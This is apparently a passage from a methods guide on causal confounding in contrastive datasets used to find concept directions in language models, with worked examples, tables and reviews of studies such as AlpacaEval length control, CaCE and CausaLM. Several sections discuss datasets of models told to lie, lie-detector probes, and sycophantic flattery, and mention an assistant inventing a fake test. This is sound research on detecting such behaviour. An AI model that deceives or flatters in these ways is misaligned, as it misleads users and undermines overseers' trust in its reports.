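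The length gap is again 30 words, and the raw direction is again (3, 3, 0). The correct answer is (3, 0, 0), whichever effect the researcher wants. Balancing length gives this result because fluency can be inferred exactly from length. If a model also encoded fluency on a separate axis, at 3 units, the raw direction would also contain −1.5 on that axis, and balancing length would remove that too. However, the balanced comparison would use only fluent answers, since no clumsy honest ones remain. Putting the rejected answers back is the better remedy.

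A formula by Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, gives the same fluency difference of −0.5 and extends to less rigid judges. The sign depends on four acceptance rates:

(rate for neither × rate for both) − (rate for deceptive only × rate for fluent only)

A filter that responds to both properties can still be harmless. If a judge accepts 40% of answers with neither property, 60% of those with one and 90% of those with both, the two sets end up with equal shares of fluent answers, 60% each, because 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6 × 0.6. But if a judge accepts 80% of the fluent lies and 20% of everything else, the share of fluent answers ends up 30 percentage points higher in the deceptive set than in the other. Anyone who keeps the rejected texts can measure these acceptance rates.

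### Why the gap does not identify its cause

All four datasets have the same gap and the same raw direction.

| Reason for the 30-word gap | Raw direction | After balancing length | Total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (3, 3, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Deception adds words | (3, 3, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 3, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Deception and difficulty add words | (3, 3, 0) | (3, 0, −3) | (3, 3, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
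| Judge's filter | (3, 3, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |

A researcher who wants the total effect should balance length in only the first and last of the four datasets. For the direct effect, they should balance it in every dataset except the third, where balancing replaces one error with another.

D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023), in *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem*, built a similar set of four datasets for teaching. In each, the unadjusted slope of the outcome on the exposure is 1, and the exposure has a correlation of 0.7 with a covariate. Adjusting for the covariate lowers the slope to 0.50 when it is a confounder and to 0.55 when it is a collider. The true effects are 0.5 and 1, so adjusting is right for the confounder and badly wrong for the collider. Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, notes more generally that no statistical test can distinguish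 a confounder from a collider that precedes the treatment.

Knowing when a covariate is set helps somewhat in deciding whether to balance it. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues show that adjusting only for values measured before the exposure gives the correct total effect in three of their four datasets. The exception is M-bias, where the estimate is 0.88 instead of 1. For texts, balancing only covariates set before the text is written gives the total effect in the first three datasets above. It fails for the dataset that the judge filters after the texts are written.

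### Balancing difficulty as well

In the third dataset, the matched sets differ in difficulty, which suggests balancing difficulty as well as length. This is unnecessary for the total effect, because the raw direction is already correct. It is the right approach for the direct effect, but in the coin-toss version no honest and deceptive answers match on both variables. On easy topics, every honest answer has 100 words and every deceptive one has 130, while on hard topics the lengths are 130 and 160. Length and difficulty together therefore determine the label, so there is no overlap. Regression fails for the same reason, because any one of the three variables can be computed from the other two.

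Noise restores some overlap. In the normal version, lengths within each set follow a bell curve, and the two curves are a words apart. The largest share of each set that can find a partner of equal length is 2Φ(−a/2σ), where σ is the standard deviation of length within a set and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the researcher matches on length alone, σ² is b² + s². If she also holds difficulty fixed, it is only s². With a and b at 30 words:

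| Noise s (words) | Matched on length only | Resulting direction | Matched on length and difficulty | Resulting direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | (3, 0, −3) | 0% | none |
| 10 | 64% | (3, 0, −2.7) | 13% | (3, 0, 0) |
| 30 | 72% | (3, 0, −1.5) | 62% | (3, 0, 0) |
| 60 | 82% | (3, 0, −0.6) | 80% | (3, 0, 0) |

When there is little noise, matching on length alone gives a biased comparison, even though it matches nearly two thirds of the texts. These matches are possible mostly because difficulty varies, and that variation also causes the bias. A sharp fall in the number of matches after adding difficulty is therefore a warning about the length-only match.

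Gui and Veitch deal with poor overlap by learning a representation of the text that keeps enough information to account for confounding and discards the rest. This suits a total effect, where length can be discarded, but not a direct effect, which requires holding length fixed. With no noise, the researcher would need new texts to estimate the direct effect, such as 100-word lies about easy topics.

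## Length, tone and vocabulary in found, generated and rewritten text

No statistic could distinguish the datasets in the numerical example, but knowing how the texts were produced would. Researchers make contrastive datasets in three main ways. They collect existing text and label it afterwards, they tell a model to write with or without the concept and take the label from the instruction, or they have a person or model rewrite a text so that only the concept changes. The same covariate often has a different causal role in each.

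### Where the label comes from

Found text is written before it is labelled. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) uses a diagram in which a writer's hidden intent produces the whole sentence, and annotators choose a label after reading it. Source, author and topic can also shape the sentence. Annotators judge by the words, so vocabulary is itself a cause of the recorded label. Any word that sways them will therefore differ in frequency between the two sets, whatever the writer meant.

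Model-generated text can have the same causal structure as found text. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) prompted a model with toxic comments, let it write up to 64 tokens, and labeled a response toxic if a classifier scored it at 0.5 or more, so no label was set before the text was written.

If a coin toss decides whether the model is told to lie, the label shares no causes with any other variable. Estimating the total effect then requires no covariate balancing, provided that the model follows the instruction and the instruction changes only the concept.

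Paired rewrites keep the topic and source fixed, but the rewriter may make unintended changes. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, had GPT-4 Turbo minimally revise answers by a smaller model. The original and revised answers shared 43% of their tokens, compared with 18% for separate answers by two different models. However, the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to make the answers clearer, more correct and more engaging, so a direction from these pairs would mix all three.

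### Length and deception

A difference in length may come from the prompts. In *Rift* (2026), the prompts that made a model lie contained role-play instructions and were longer than the honest prompts. *Rift* measured how many dimensions the activations occupy, a number that tends to rise with the number of tokens. It was 1.49 times as high for lies, and still 1.33 times as high after the experimenters padded the honest prompts to equal length with a repeated filler word. *Rift* concludes that the gap is due to deception. The padding rules out token count as the full explanation, but only the lie prompts contained role-play, which could account for the remaining gap.

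Deception can also change the length of an answer. *RogueAI* (2026) analyzed 2,269 answers from a game in which players question a truthful and a deceptive agent. The deceptive agent gave shorter answers, hedged more, and asked the player three times as many questions. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) also found that lies were shorter than honest answers, averaging 242 tokens against 291 for one model and 222 against 274 for another. In one example, the honest answer describes a hotel's data breach and recommends next steps, while the deceptive one denies in two sentences that anything happened.

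The backup lie at the start was longer than the truth because the assistant had to invent a test. Concealing something tends to shorten an answer, while fabricating something tends to lengthen it. A dataset with both kinds of lie could therefore have no overall length gap even though length is a mediator for each kind.

Selecting on length, even unintentionally, can introduce bias. Hollinsworth and colleagues stopped generation at 384 tokens and discarded unfinished answers. Honest answers were longer, so they probably reached the limit more often, and the true length gap may be larger than the recorded one. They kept only prompts with both an honest and a deceptive answer, so the two sets cover the same situations. But the limit could still favor terse honest answers, and the direction would then also reflect that style.

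### Tone and sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A warm tone may come from the persona that a model has adopted. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) cites a finding by Shah and colleagues that a persona's agreeableness correlates with its sycophancy at up to 0.87. Suppose a dataset takes its sycophantic answers from a supportive friend and its frank ones from a strict reviewer. The diagram is then

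sycophancy ← persona → tone → activations

and the researcher should balance the persona.

When an assistant softens its verdict to please a user, tone is a mediator. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise was for the user's work, rather than the user as a person or the process behind the work. A dataset meant to capture the total effect of sycophancy should include this praise. Measuring the direct effect, with praise held fixed, also seems feasible, because *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that steering toward sycophantic agreement left praise unchanged.

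Matching on a broad sycophancy score would create bias. The judge in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) gives a single score from 0 to 100 that covers agreeing with wrong claims, flattering poor work, validating bad plans and giving in to pressure. If a researcher wants a direction for agreeing with wrong claims and matches agreeing and disagreeing answers on this score, the disagreeing answers can only reach the same score by flattering or validating more. The resulting direction would therefore point partly away from praise.

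Sometimes the label is too broad, and balancing tone does not help. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) computed a direction from cases where a model agreed or disagreed with a user, and steered the model toward disagreement. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both of two opposite opinions, but it also fell by 14% on true statements, such as that the Earth is round. The direction therefore included agreement in general. Separating sycophancy from general agreement would require a dataset in which the model both agrees and disagrees with true and false statements.

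### Vocabulary and toxicity

Vocabulary often reflects the topic. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) lists the tokens closest to the toxicity direction in two versions of a small model. They include "hate" and "stupid", but also names of ethnic and sexual minorities. A plausible explanation is that discussions of these groups attract abuse, since the names are not toxic in themselves. In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (2024), Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible for toxic answers in two models. After adjusting for conversation topic, they found that responsibility was spread more widely across the network.

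The author's dialect can have a similar effect through the annotators. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found that annotators with higher scores for racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Balancing dialect would deal with the bias against African American English, but some toxic anti-Black posts would still be in the non-toxic set.

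Vocabulary can also be a mediator, since a writer who decides to insult someone may choose swear words to do it. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) found that the toxic directions in several layers of GPT-2 correspond mainly to swear words. This fits a mediator, but it would equally fit a dataset whose toxic texts came from a coarser forum. (Some words may instead be part of what "toxic" means, which is a separate problem.)

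Matching on swear words is risky because people also swear in friendly, informal conversation. Among posts with equal amounts of swearing, the non-toxic ones come disproportionately from such conversation. Matching would therefore make the toxic set more formal, just as matching on length made the deceptive answers easier in the numerical example.

### What an instruction carries besides the concept

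Hollinsworth and colleagues told models to deceive with prompts that mentioned "a special mission" or a "deceptive mode". Some of the lies are theatrical, with nervous laughter and stage directions that do not appear in the honest answers to the same questions. Random assignment would not have prevented this difference in tone, because the instruction produces both the lie and the theatrics. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the instruction, which may be larger than the effect of deception.

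The instruction and the behavior can also come apart. Between 27% and 29% of the deceptive answers came without any deception prompt, and a judge model supplied the final label. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied", when both instructions are equally common:

½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the rate of lying under that instruction. If a model lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 80% of the time when told to deceive, the two labels agree in 87.5% of cases. Relabeling by behavior fixes the mismatch but gives up the protection of the coin toss, because topics that tempt the model to lie can then influence the label.

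The most detailed evidence on compound instructions comes from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026). They collected 8,916 answers from three models, each speaking either as a helpful assistant or as one of 15 personas who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. The system prompt alone predicts whether an answer is true, so they removed this clue by placing true and false answers after the same persona prompt. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random true answer above a random false one (0.5 is chance).

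| Detector's training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Same statements after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Simple facts, plus questions with an order to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 |

These results are for Llama 3.3 70B. The first detector uses the same design as the one in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Perfectly balancing the replies didn't help, because the detector learned only from the instruction.

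The shared prompt is a demanding test because it reverses two correlations. The true answer now violates the prompt, and the model assigns it a lower probability than the false one. In a separate test, where the true answer broke a formatting rule and the false one followed it, the researchers' detector scored 1.0 because its training data included true answers that violated an instruction. Eight of the nine earlier detectors fell below chance, and the ninth scored 0.956 but ranked answers backwards in two other tests. The researchers expect that other confounders remain, and one result supports this. On another model, the detector based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt.

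Some wording differences arise before the lie. In one test in *Telling FIBS* (2026), models answer questions with an answer key in view, then say whether they would have given the same answer without it. Their earlier reasoning mentions the key in 98–100% of the deceptive cases and 60–74% of the honest ones. The lie comes later, so it cannot have caused these mentions. Reliance on the key probably explains both the mentions and the lie, so leaving out the reasoning, as one version of the test does, removes a clue to which cases are deceptive without removing any effect of lying.

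A model that generates its own pairs can introduce similar differences. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) show that pairs such as "young woman" and "old man" give an age direction that also changes gender, and they ask for balanced wording instead.

### Varying the generator and the wording

A researcher can check for unintended differences in generated text by using several generators and several wordings of each instruction, computing a direction for every combination, and comparing the directions. A component that appears with only one wording probably came from that wording.

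*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) shows how much a difference in length can change a conclusion. It examines a score for how strongly each attention head contributes to social bias, which length can confound just as it can confound a contrastive dataset. The models either chose between two social groups, which counted as unfair, or declined to choose, which usually took more words. The ranking of heads by their relation to length was almost the exact reverse of their ranking by unfairness, with a correlation of −0.95 in one model, so the score seemed to measure length.

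Alam then asked the same 60 questions with prompts for detailed or brief answers, which supplied the long unfair answers and short fair ones that the original data lacked. Across all prompts, the score still correlated with length at −0.76. Within individual prompts, this correlation ranged from −0.68 to +0.22, while the score's correlation with the unfair label was always positive. For the brief answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the score. Overall, the choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation, so most of the apparent length effect came from differences between prompts.

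The experiment ruled out length as the explanation but did not show that the score measures unfairness. Among the brief answers, the unfair label coincided with the presence of a group's name in 59 of 60 cases. This is partly because the labeling rule depends on whether the name appears, so adding prompts cannot separate the label from the name.

A component that persists across generators could be a direct effect of the concept, a mediator, or a habit they all share. One that varies could still be a real effect of the concept, since deception might lengthen answers from a model that fabricates and shorten answers from one that conceals.

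Successful steering alone does not show that each component of a vector belongs to the concept either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that, to a first approximation, different vectors can have identical effects on a model's output, because some directions have no effect on later layers. In their experiments, adding a random perpendicular vector made little difference to the measured traits across different sets of prompts. In one case, two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had similar effects. This might also mean that neither had much effect, but the proof does not depend on this result.

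### Filters as selection

Most datasets are filtered before anyone computes a direction. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022) notes that the remedy for collider bias is to avoid conditioning on the common effect. But filtering may already have conditioned on one, and balancing the remaining texts may not undo this.

A filter that removes a fraction f of a set can change the share of texts with any yes-or-no property by at most f, which limits the bias it can introduce. For the larger model that Hollinsworth and colleagues used, refusals and answers that the judge found ambiguous made up less than 2% of responses, so removing them can't have had much effect. For the smaller model, they made up about 11%. The judge that Al Zami and colleagues used removed 31% of replies, so it could have introduced much more bias.

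A filter that removes whole questions, rather than single texts, keeps the questions the same in both sets. Von Klinski and colleagues filtered this way, keeping a question only if the answers from all three models passed a judge. However, their dataset therefore represents only questions on which every model plainly contradicts the facts, and a detector that does well on it might still miss hesitant lies.

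Filtering answers for correctness can also select for length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that incorrect answers tend to be longer than correct ones, and that length alone often detects them about as well as more complex methods. If a researcher keeps only the correct honest answers, to be sure that the model knows the truth, but doesn't filter the lies, the honest answers become shorter on average. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid this by sampling five answers to each question beforehand and dropping the question from both sets if the assistant gets it wrong.

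Perplexity filters remove texts to which a model assigns low probability. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that selecting reasoning texts by their probability also selects on the length of each reasoning step, which influences selection about 100 times as much as total length does. Von Klinski and colleagues note that honest answers are usually more probable than dishonest ones. In a deception dataset, both honesty and step length would therefore affect whether a text passes the filter, which makes passing the filter a collider.

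Researchers also filter rewrites. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues rejected revisions that changed the length too much, mainly because these came from a misunderstood prompt. If the concept changes length, the same rule would discard the pairs with the largest effect mediated by length, and the estimate would lie between the total and the direct effect. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training models that score answers, rejects rewrites that share too few tokens with the original or, in some domains, fail to preserve its numbers. If no rewrite survives, it records zero sensitivity to the change, so an untested case is treated the same as a tested case with no measured sensitivity.

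*ConVAWG* (2026) builds pairs for toxicity steering using toxicity thresholds and filters for length and similarity, but withholds the exact values until publication. Without those values and the rejected texts, other researchers cannot tell how much the filters changed the steering direction.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval and the problem of overlap

Researchers who rank language models have faced the length problem for years. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Judges tend to prefer longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression of the form

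P(win) = logistic(model + length difference + instruction)

and then set the length difference to zero.

The abstract of "Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" calls length a confounder, but the method section calls it an undesirable mediator and describes the result as a direct effect. The method section is right, because the choice of model affects the length of the answers, which in turn affects the judge's preference. Every model answers the same instructions, so the ordinary win rate is a fair estimate of the total effect on that preference. The length-controlled rate estimates the direct effect instead, and the paper lists as a limitation its assumption that users want a comparison at equal length.

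The instruction term matters for more than precision, the stated reason for including it. An instruction can affect both the length difference and the judge's preference, and estimating a direct effect requires balancing such common causes.

When the researchers asked the baseline model for concise or detailed answers, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without the adjustment, but only from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. The adjustment also raised the correlation with rankings based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

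D'Oosterlinck and colleagues object that the method does not check whether the model's answer lengths overlap with the baseline's. If a model always writes longer answers than the baseline, there are no answers of equal length, and the regression has to extrapolate. They suspect that this explains why one of their models did surprisingly well after training had lengthened its answers by 1,883 characters on average. Dubois and colleagues tried an attack that shows how badly extrapolation can fail. They cut GPT-4's weak answers to a few characters and left intact the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the failures to length, and the adjusted win rate reached 25.9%, compared with an ordinary rate of 3.7%. Penalizing the length term reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

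Comparing answers within length groups shows which lengths are missing from one set, but Dubois and colleagues found that the comparison becomes unstable when a group has few answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest filling the gaps by asking the model for shorter or longer answers, as Alam did. For a contrastive dataset, a researcher can plot the lengths of both sets and generate texts at the lengths that one set lacks. Both sets should be generated with the same length requests, since the request itself can change the activations.

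Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, replaced extrapolation with reference answers written at similar lengths. They also found that judges mostly reward the information that comes with length. Repeating an answer three times lowered its win rate, while asking for more detail raised it. *Penalizing Length* (2025) tests the effects of added correct content and verbosity separately. In a deception dataset, two answers with equal word counts may contain different numbers of invented details, so a researcher who wants to hold detail fixed should measure it.

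Regression is still a common way to control for length. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses the length control built into Arena-Hard-v2, a newer benchmark. The control lowers the score of the paper's own method from 20.4 to 17.3 on hard prompts. *Play Favorites* (2025) fits a separate length term for each judge and finds that this hardly changes the judges' preference for their own outputs. However, regression does not remove all of the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29% just by changing the requested length.

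*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) applies the idea to activations by finding a length direction inside each judge and removing it. This changes the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. The bias is smaller but reversed, so removing a direction may not give the same result as equalizing lengths.

### What to balance in each design

The table gives a starting point for each combination. "Source" includes the author, persona and topic where these differ between the sets. To estimate a direct effect, the researcher must also balance other common causes of the covariate and the activations, and check overlap.

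| Covariate | Design | Likely role | For the total effect | For the direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, with deception | Found text | Stands in for source or question; may also be a mediator | Balance source and question, not length | Balance length as well |
| Length, with deception | Generated on instruction | Mediator, or a side effect of the instruction | Leave length alone; vary the wording | Request short and long answers of both kinds to the same questions |
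| Length, with deception | Paired rewrites | Mediator, or an off-target change | Let length change; check the rewriter's habits | Request rewrites of equal length |
| Tone, with sycophancy | Found text | Stands in for author or persona; may also be a mediator | Balance author and persona, not tone | Balance tone as well |
| Tone, with sycophancy | Generated on instruction | Mediator, or part of a compound instruction | Use one persona; vary the wording | Request warm and cool answers of both kinds |
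| Tone, with sycophancy | Paired rewrites | Mediator, or an off-target change | Let tone change; check the rewriter's habits | Request the same tone and check it |
| Vocabulary, with toxicity | Found text | Stands in for topic or dialect; sways annotators; may also be a mediator | Balance topic and dialect; check the labels | Balance selected words as well, but not those that define toxicity |
| Vocabulary, with toxicity | Generated on instruction | Mediator, or copied from the instruction | Use the same topics; vary the wording | Request both kinds with and without swearing |
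| Vocabulary, with toxicity | Paired rewrites | Mediator, or an off-target change | Let word choice change; keep the topic | Fix selected words that do not define toxicity |
| Judge score, refusal, correctness or perplexity | Any | Often a collider | Do not match on it; keep rejected texts and compare | The same |

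## Tests against known and human-written counterfactuals: CaCE and CEBaB

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers tested explanation methods on images and texts that came with counterfactuals, versions in which only one concept had changed. The counterfactuals gave the true effect of that concept on a classifier, and the methods had to estimate this effect without seeing the counterfactuals. The models were small by current standards, and the experiments measured effects on a classifier's output rather than its activations, but they show how badly a confounder can distort a comparison of examples with and without a concept.

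### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, imagine a network that recognizes bicycles and learned from photographs in which bicycles and cars often appear together. If editing out the cars leaves the bicycle score unchanged, cars have no effect on the classifier, however strong the correlation. For a concept C₀ that is present (1) or absent (0), an image I and a classifier f, the causal concept effect is

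CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)]

This looks like the formula for a total effect, with the classifier's output in place of the activations. What it includes depends on the structural model behind the do-operator, which has two steps:

(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(noise)

I = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, separate noise)

The function h produces all the concepts together, and g turns them into an image. The intervention overwrites C₀ after h has run, so the other concepts keep their values. Goyal and colleagues must therefore assume that one concept can change alone. They note that this may fail when concepts exclude one another. For example, if "day" and "night" are separate concepts, switching on "night" requires switching off "day".

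The result also depends on g. For example, pasting a picture of a car onto a photograph adds a car but omits effects a real car might have, such as casting a shadow or blocking a bicycle lane.

For comparison, they also computed the plain conditional difference, which they call ConExp:

ConExp = E[f(I) | C₀ = 1] − E[f(I) | C₀ = 0]

ConExp has no do-operator and does not adjust for other concepts. It is a difference of means computed on a classifier's outputs rather than on activations.

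### TCAV and its learned direction

The other method in the comparison uses a concept direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". To find out whether stripes matter to a network that recognizes zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs the network on both, and trains a linear classifier to separate the activations at one layer. The vector v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector. The sensitivity of the zebra output to stripes, for a given picture, is the directional derivative

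S = ∇f · v

which measures how fast the output rises when the activations move a little way along v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. Since even a random set of pictures yields some vector, Kim and colleagues retrain it, typically 500 times, and test whether the scores differ from 0.5 on average.

The score uses only the sign of S. A score of 0.76 means the output rises for 76% of the pictures, by any amount, so the score is not on the same scale as CaCE.

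This can turn slight confounding into a maximal score. Suppose a network sorts pictures of red and green bars into horizontal and vertical. Its activations have one axis for orientation (1 for horizontal, 0 for vertical) and one for color (1 for red, 0 for green), and its output for "horizontal" depends only on the orientation axis. The two orientations are equally common, and 60% of horizontal bars are red, compared with 40% of vertical bars. Then 60% of red bars are horizontal, compared with 40% of green bars, so the difference of means between red and green is (0.2, 1). Moving along this vector raises the output for "horizontal" in every picture because of the 0.2, so color scores 1.00 even though it doesn't affect the output.

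A linear classifier could avoid this error by using only the color axis. But if the network has discarded color by that layer, the classifier can infer color only from orientation.

Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector. The top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the executives in the example pictures wore suits. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a case from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appear almost exclusively on men. The vectors for the two concepts point in nearly the same direction, and steering an image generator toward "necktie" also adds facial hair. According to *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), this happens because researchers fit each vector separately, so nothing prevents a vector from picking up correlations in its training data.

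The comparison set matters as much as the concept set. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, derive the mean and covariance of such vectors and find that the vectors can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of non-concept examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends obtaining a vector for an irrelevant feature that correlates with a class by taking all the examples from one class, which balances the class by holding it constant. In the calculation above, comparing red and green horizontal bars would give the correct answer, (0, 1).

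### The colored bars

Goyal and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with real networks. Each image contained one red or green bar, placed horizontally or vertically, and they trained a small network to classify the bar's orientation. They drew the images themselves, so they could recolor any bar without changing its position or width and measure the true CaCE, which is the average change in the network's output.

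| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True CaCE | ConExp | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the mildly unbalanced dataset, the network did not use color at all, but both methods indicated that it did. In the most unbalanced dataset, color had a true effect of 0.58, but both methods gave the highest possible value.

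The ConExp values would be about the same whether or not the network used color. For a perfect classifier that never uses color, ConExp is the share of horizontal bars among the red ones minus the share among the green ones. If the two orientations are equally common, this difference is 0.20, 0.64, 0.96 and 0.98 for the four rows, and the measured values are within 0.05 of these. ConExp therefore measures how color and orientation are correlated in the dataset.

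In the causal diagram, orientation and color are associated, both affect the image, and the image determines the output. Orientation lies on the only back-door path, so comparing red and green bars of the same orientation would recover the true effect, given enough images. In the last row this would take a large dataset, because only 1% of the horizontal bars are green.

A network does not always use a concept that correlates strongly with the label. In another version, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. With enough training data, the network ignored color, so CaCE was zero, while the TCAV score was 1.0.

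### Photographs and two diagnostic tests

Goyal and colleagues considered back-door adjustment hopeless for ordinary photographs because nobody can list every confounder between a concept and an image. They instead trained a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, to produce the counterfactuals. One version generates both images of a pair from the same random input, changing only the concept. The other regenerates an existing image with the concept switched.

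In the most unbalanced bars dataset, where the true effect was 0.58, generating both images gave an estimate of 0.59, but regenerating existing images gave only 0.30. In photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in, the true effect was 0.69, and the same two methods gave 0.65 and 0.35. An imperfect counterfactual can therefore roughly halve the estimated effect, even when no confounder is left in the comparison.

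The test of a natural concept used CelebA photographs and a network that classifies faces as women or men. When 60% of the women and 40% of the men in the training set were blond, the effect of blond hair was 0.15 under ConExp, and the TCAV score was 0.76. Recoloring the hair with StarGAN, an image-editing model, changed the output by only 0.05 on average. With 99% of the women and 1% of the men blond, the effect was 0.52 under StarGAN and 0.75 under ConExp. StarGAN only approximates the true counterfactual. Regenerating existing images gave nearly the same effect as StarGAN (0.51 against 0.52), but both methods start from existing images, so they could share an error.

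Researchers can run two checks on a method that generates counterfactuals even when they don't know the ground truth. Goyal and colleagues ran both on images of colored digits.

In the positive test, the concept is the label itself. Changing a 3 into a 7 should move nearly all the probability from one class to another. If all of it moved, two of the ten class probabilities would change by 1, giving the maximum mean absolute change of 2/10 = 0.2. The measured value was 0.152.

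In the null test, the concept is a dummy mark that appears on each image with probability 0.5, regardless of the digit. Using the mark would not help the classifier, and the measured effect was 0.003.

Failing either test suggests the estimates are substantially wrong, but they could pass both and still be wrong. A dummy mark that appears at random has no confounders, so the null test cannot detect whether the generator also changes concepts correlated with the one it should change.

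### CausaLM: forgetting one concept and keeping another

Editing text was harder than recoloring bars. In 2021, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, still judged the automatic generation of counterfactual texts to be infeasible in most cases, so they changed the model's representation of the text instead. (Language models now write such revisions routinely.)

Their example is a classifier that rates the sentiment of political news. Adjectives may drive its decisions, but writers choose different adjectives for different politicians, and the politician affects the rest of the text too. To isolate the effect of adjectives, a researcher would make adjectives the treated concept and the politician the control concept. CausaLM then gives BERT, an early language model, additional training with the loss

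L = L_language + L_control − λ · L_treated

Here L_language is the loss on BERT's usual training tasks, L_control is the loss of a classifier that predicts the control concept from BERT's representation, and L_treated is the loss of a classifier that predicts the treated concept. The minus sign makes the training adversarial. The treated-concept classifier learns to predict its concept, while BERT learns to make that concept unpredictable and keep the control concept predictable. The weight λ sets how strongly BERT is trained to forget the treated concept. The researcher then trains one sentiment classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered one, and averages the absolute differences between their predicted probabilities.

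Feder and colleagues tested this on three concepts with counterfactual texts. For adjectives, they deleted every adjective from product and film reviews. For gender and race, they swapped names and pronouns in 33,738 template-built sentences, which the classifier sorted by mood. They varied how strongly each concept correlated with the label. They also tested INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect a concept and projects out the direction it finds. INLP does not protect any control concept.

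| Concept | Correlation with label | True effect | CausaLM | ConExp | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.06 | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | not tested |
| Adjectives | 0.76 | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | not tested |
| Gender | 0.00 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race | 0.24 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates were within 0.04 of the true effect in all nine experiments, although 0.04 is a large error relative to a small effect. For example, when race had almost no correlation with the label, the true effect was 0.014 and the estimate was 0.046.

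ConExp was too low in seven of the nine experiments, whereas in the bars it was always too high. Confounding can bias an estimate in either direction, but the low values here are partly due to how the two quantities are calculated. The true effect averages the absolute changes in individual texts, while ConExp averages first and then takes the absolute value. If swapping the gender raises a probability by 0.1 in half the texts and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half, the true effect is 0.1 and ConExp is zero. This probably explains the gap for gender in the balanced dataset, where gender was unrelated to the label.

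Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP overestimates effects because it does not preserve the control concepts. LEACE, the erasure method described earlier, had the same problem. But INLP's estimate for race was 0.591 even when race was nearly uncorrelated with the label, so losing confounders is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The INLP results also came from a different kind of classifier, which could explain some of the gap.

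The alteration removed most of the targeted information from BERT. New classifiers could predict adjectives and gender from the altered model only slightly better than chance, while accuracy on the control concepts fell by just 2 to 10 percentage points.

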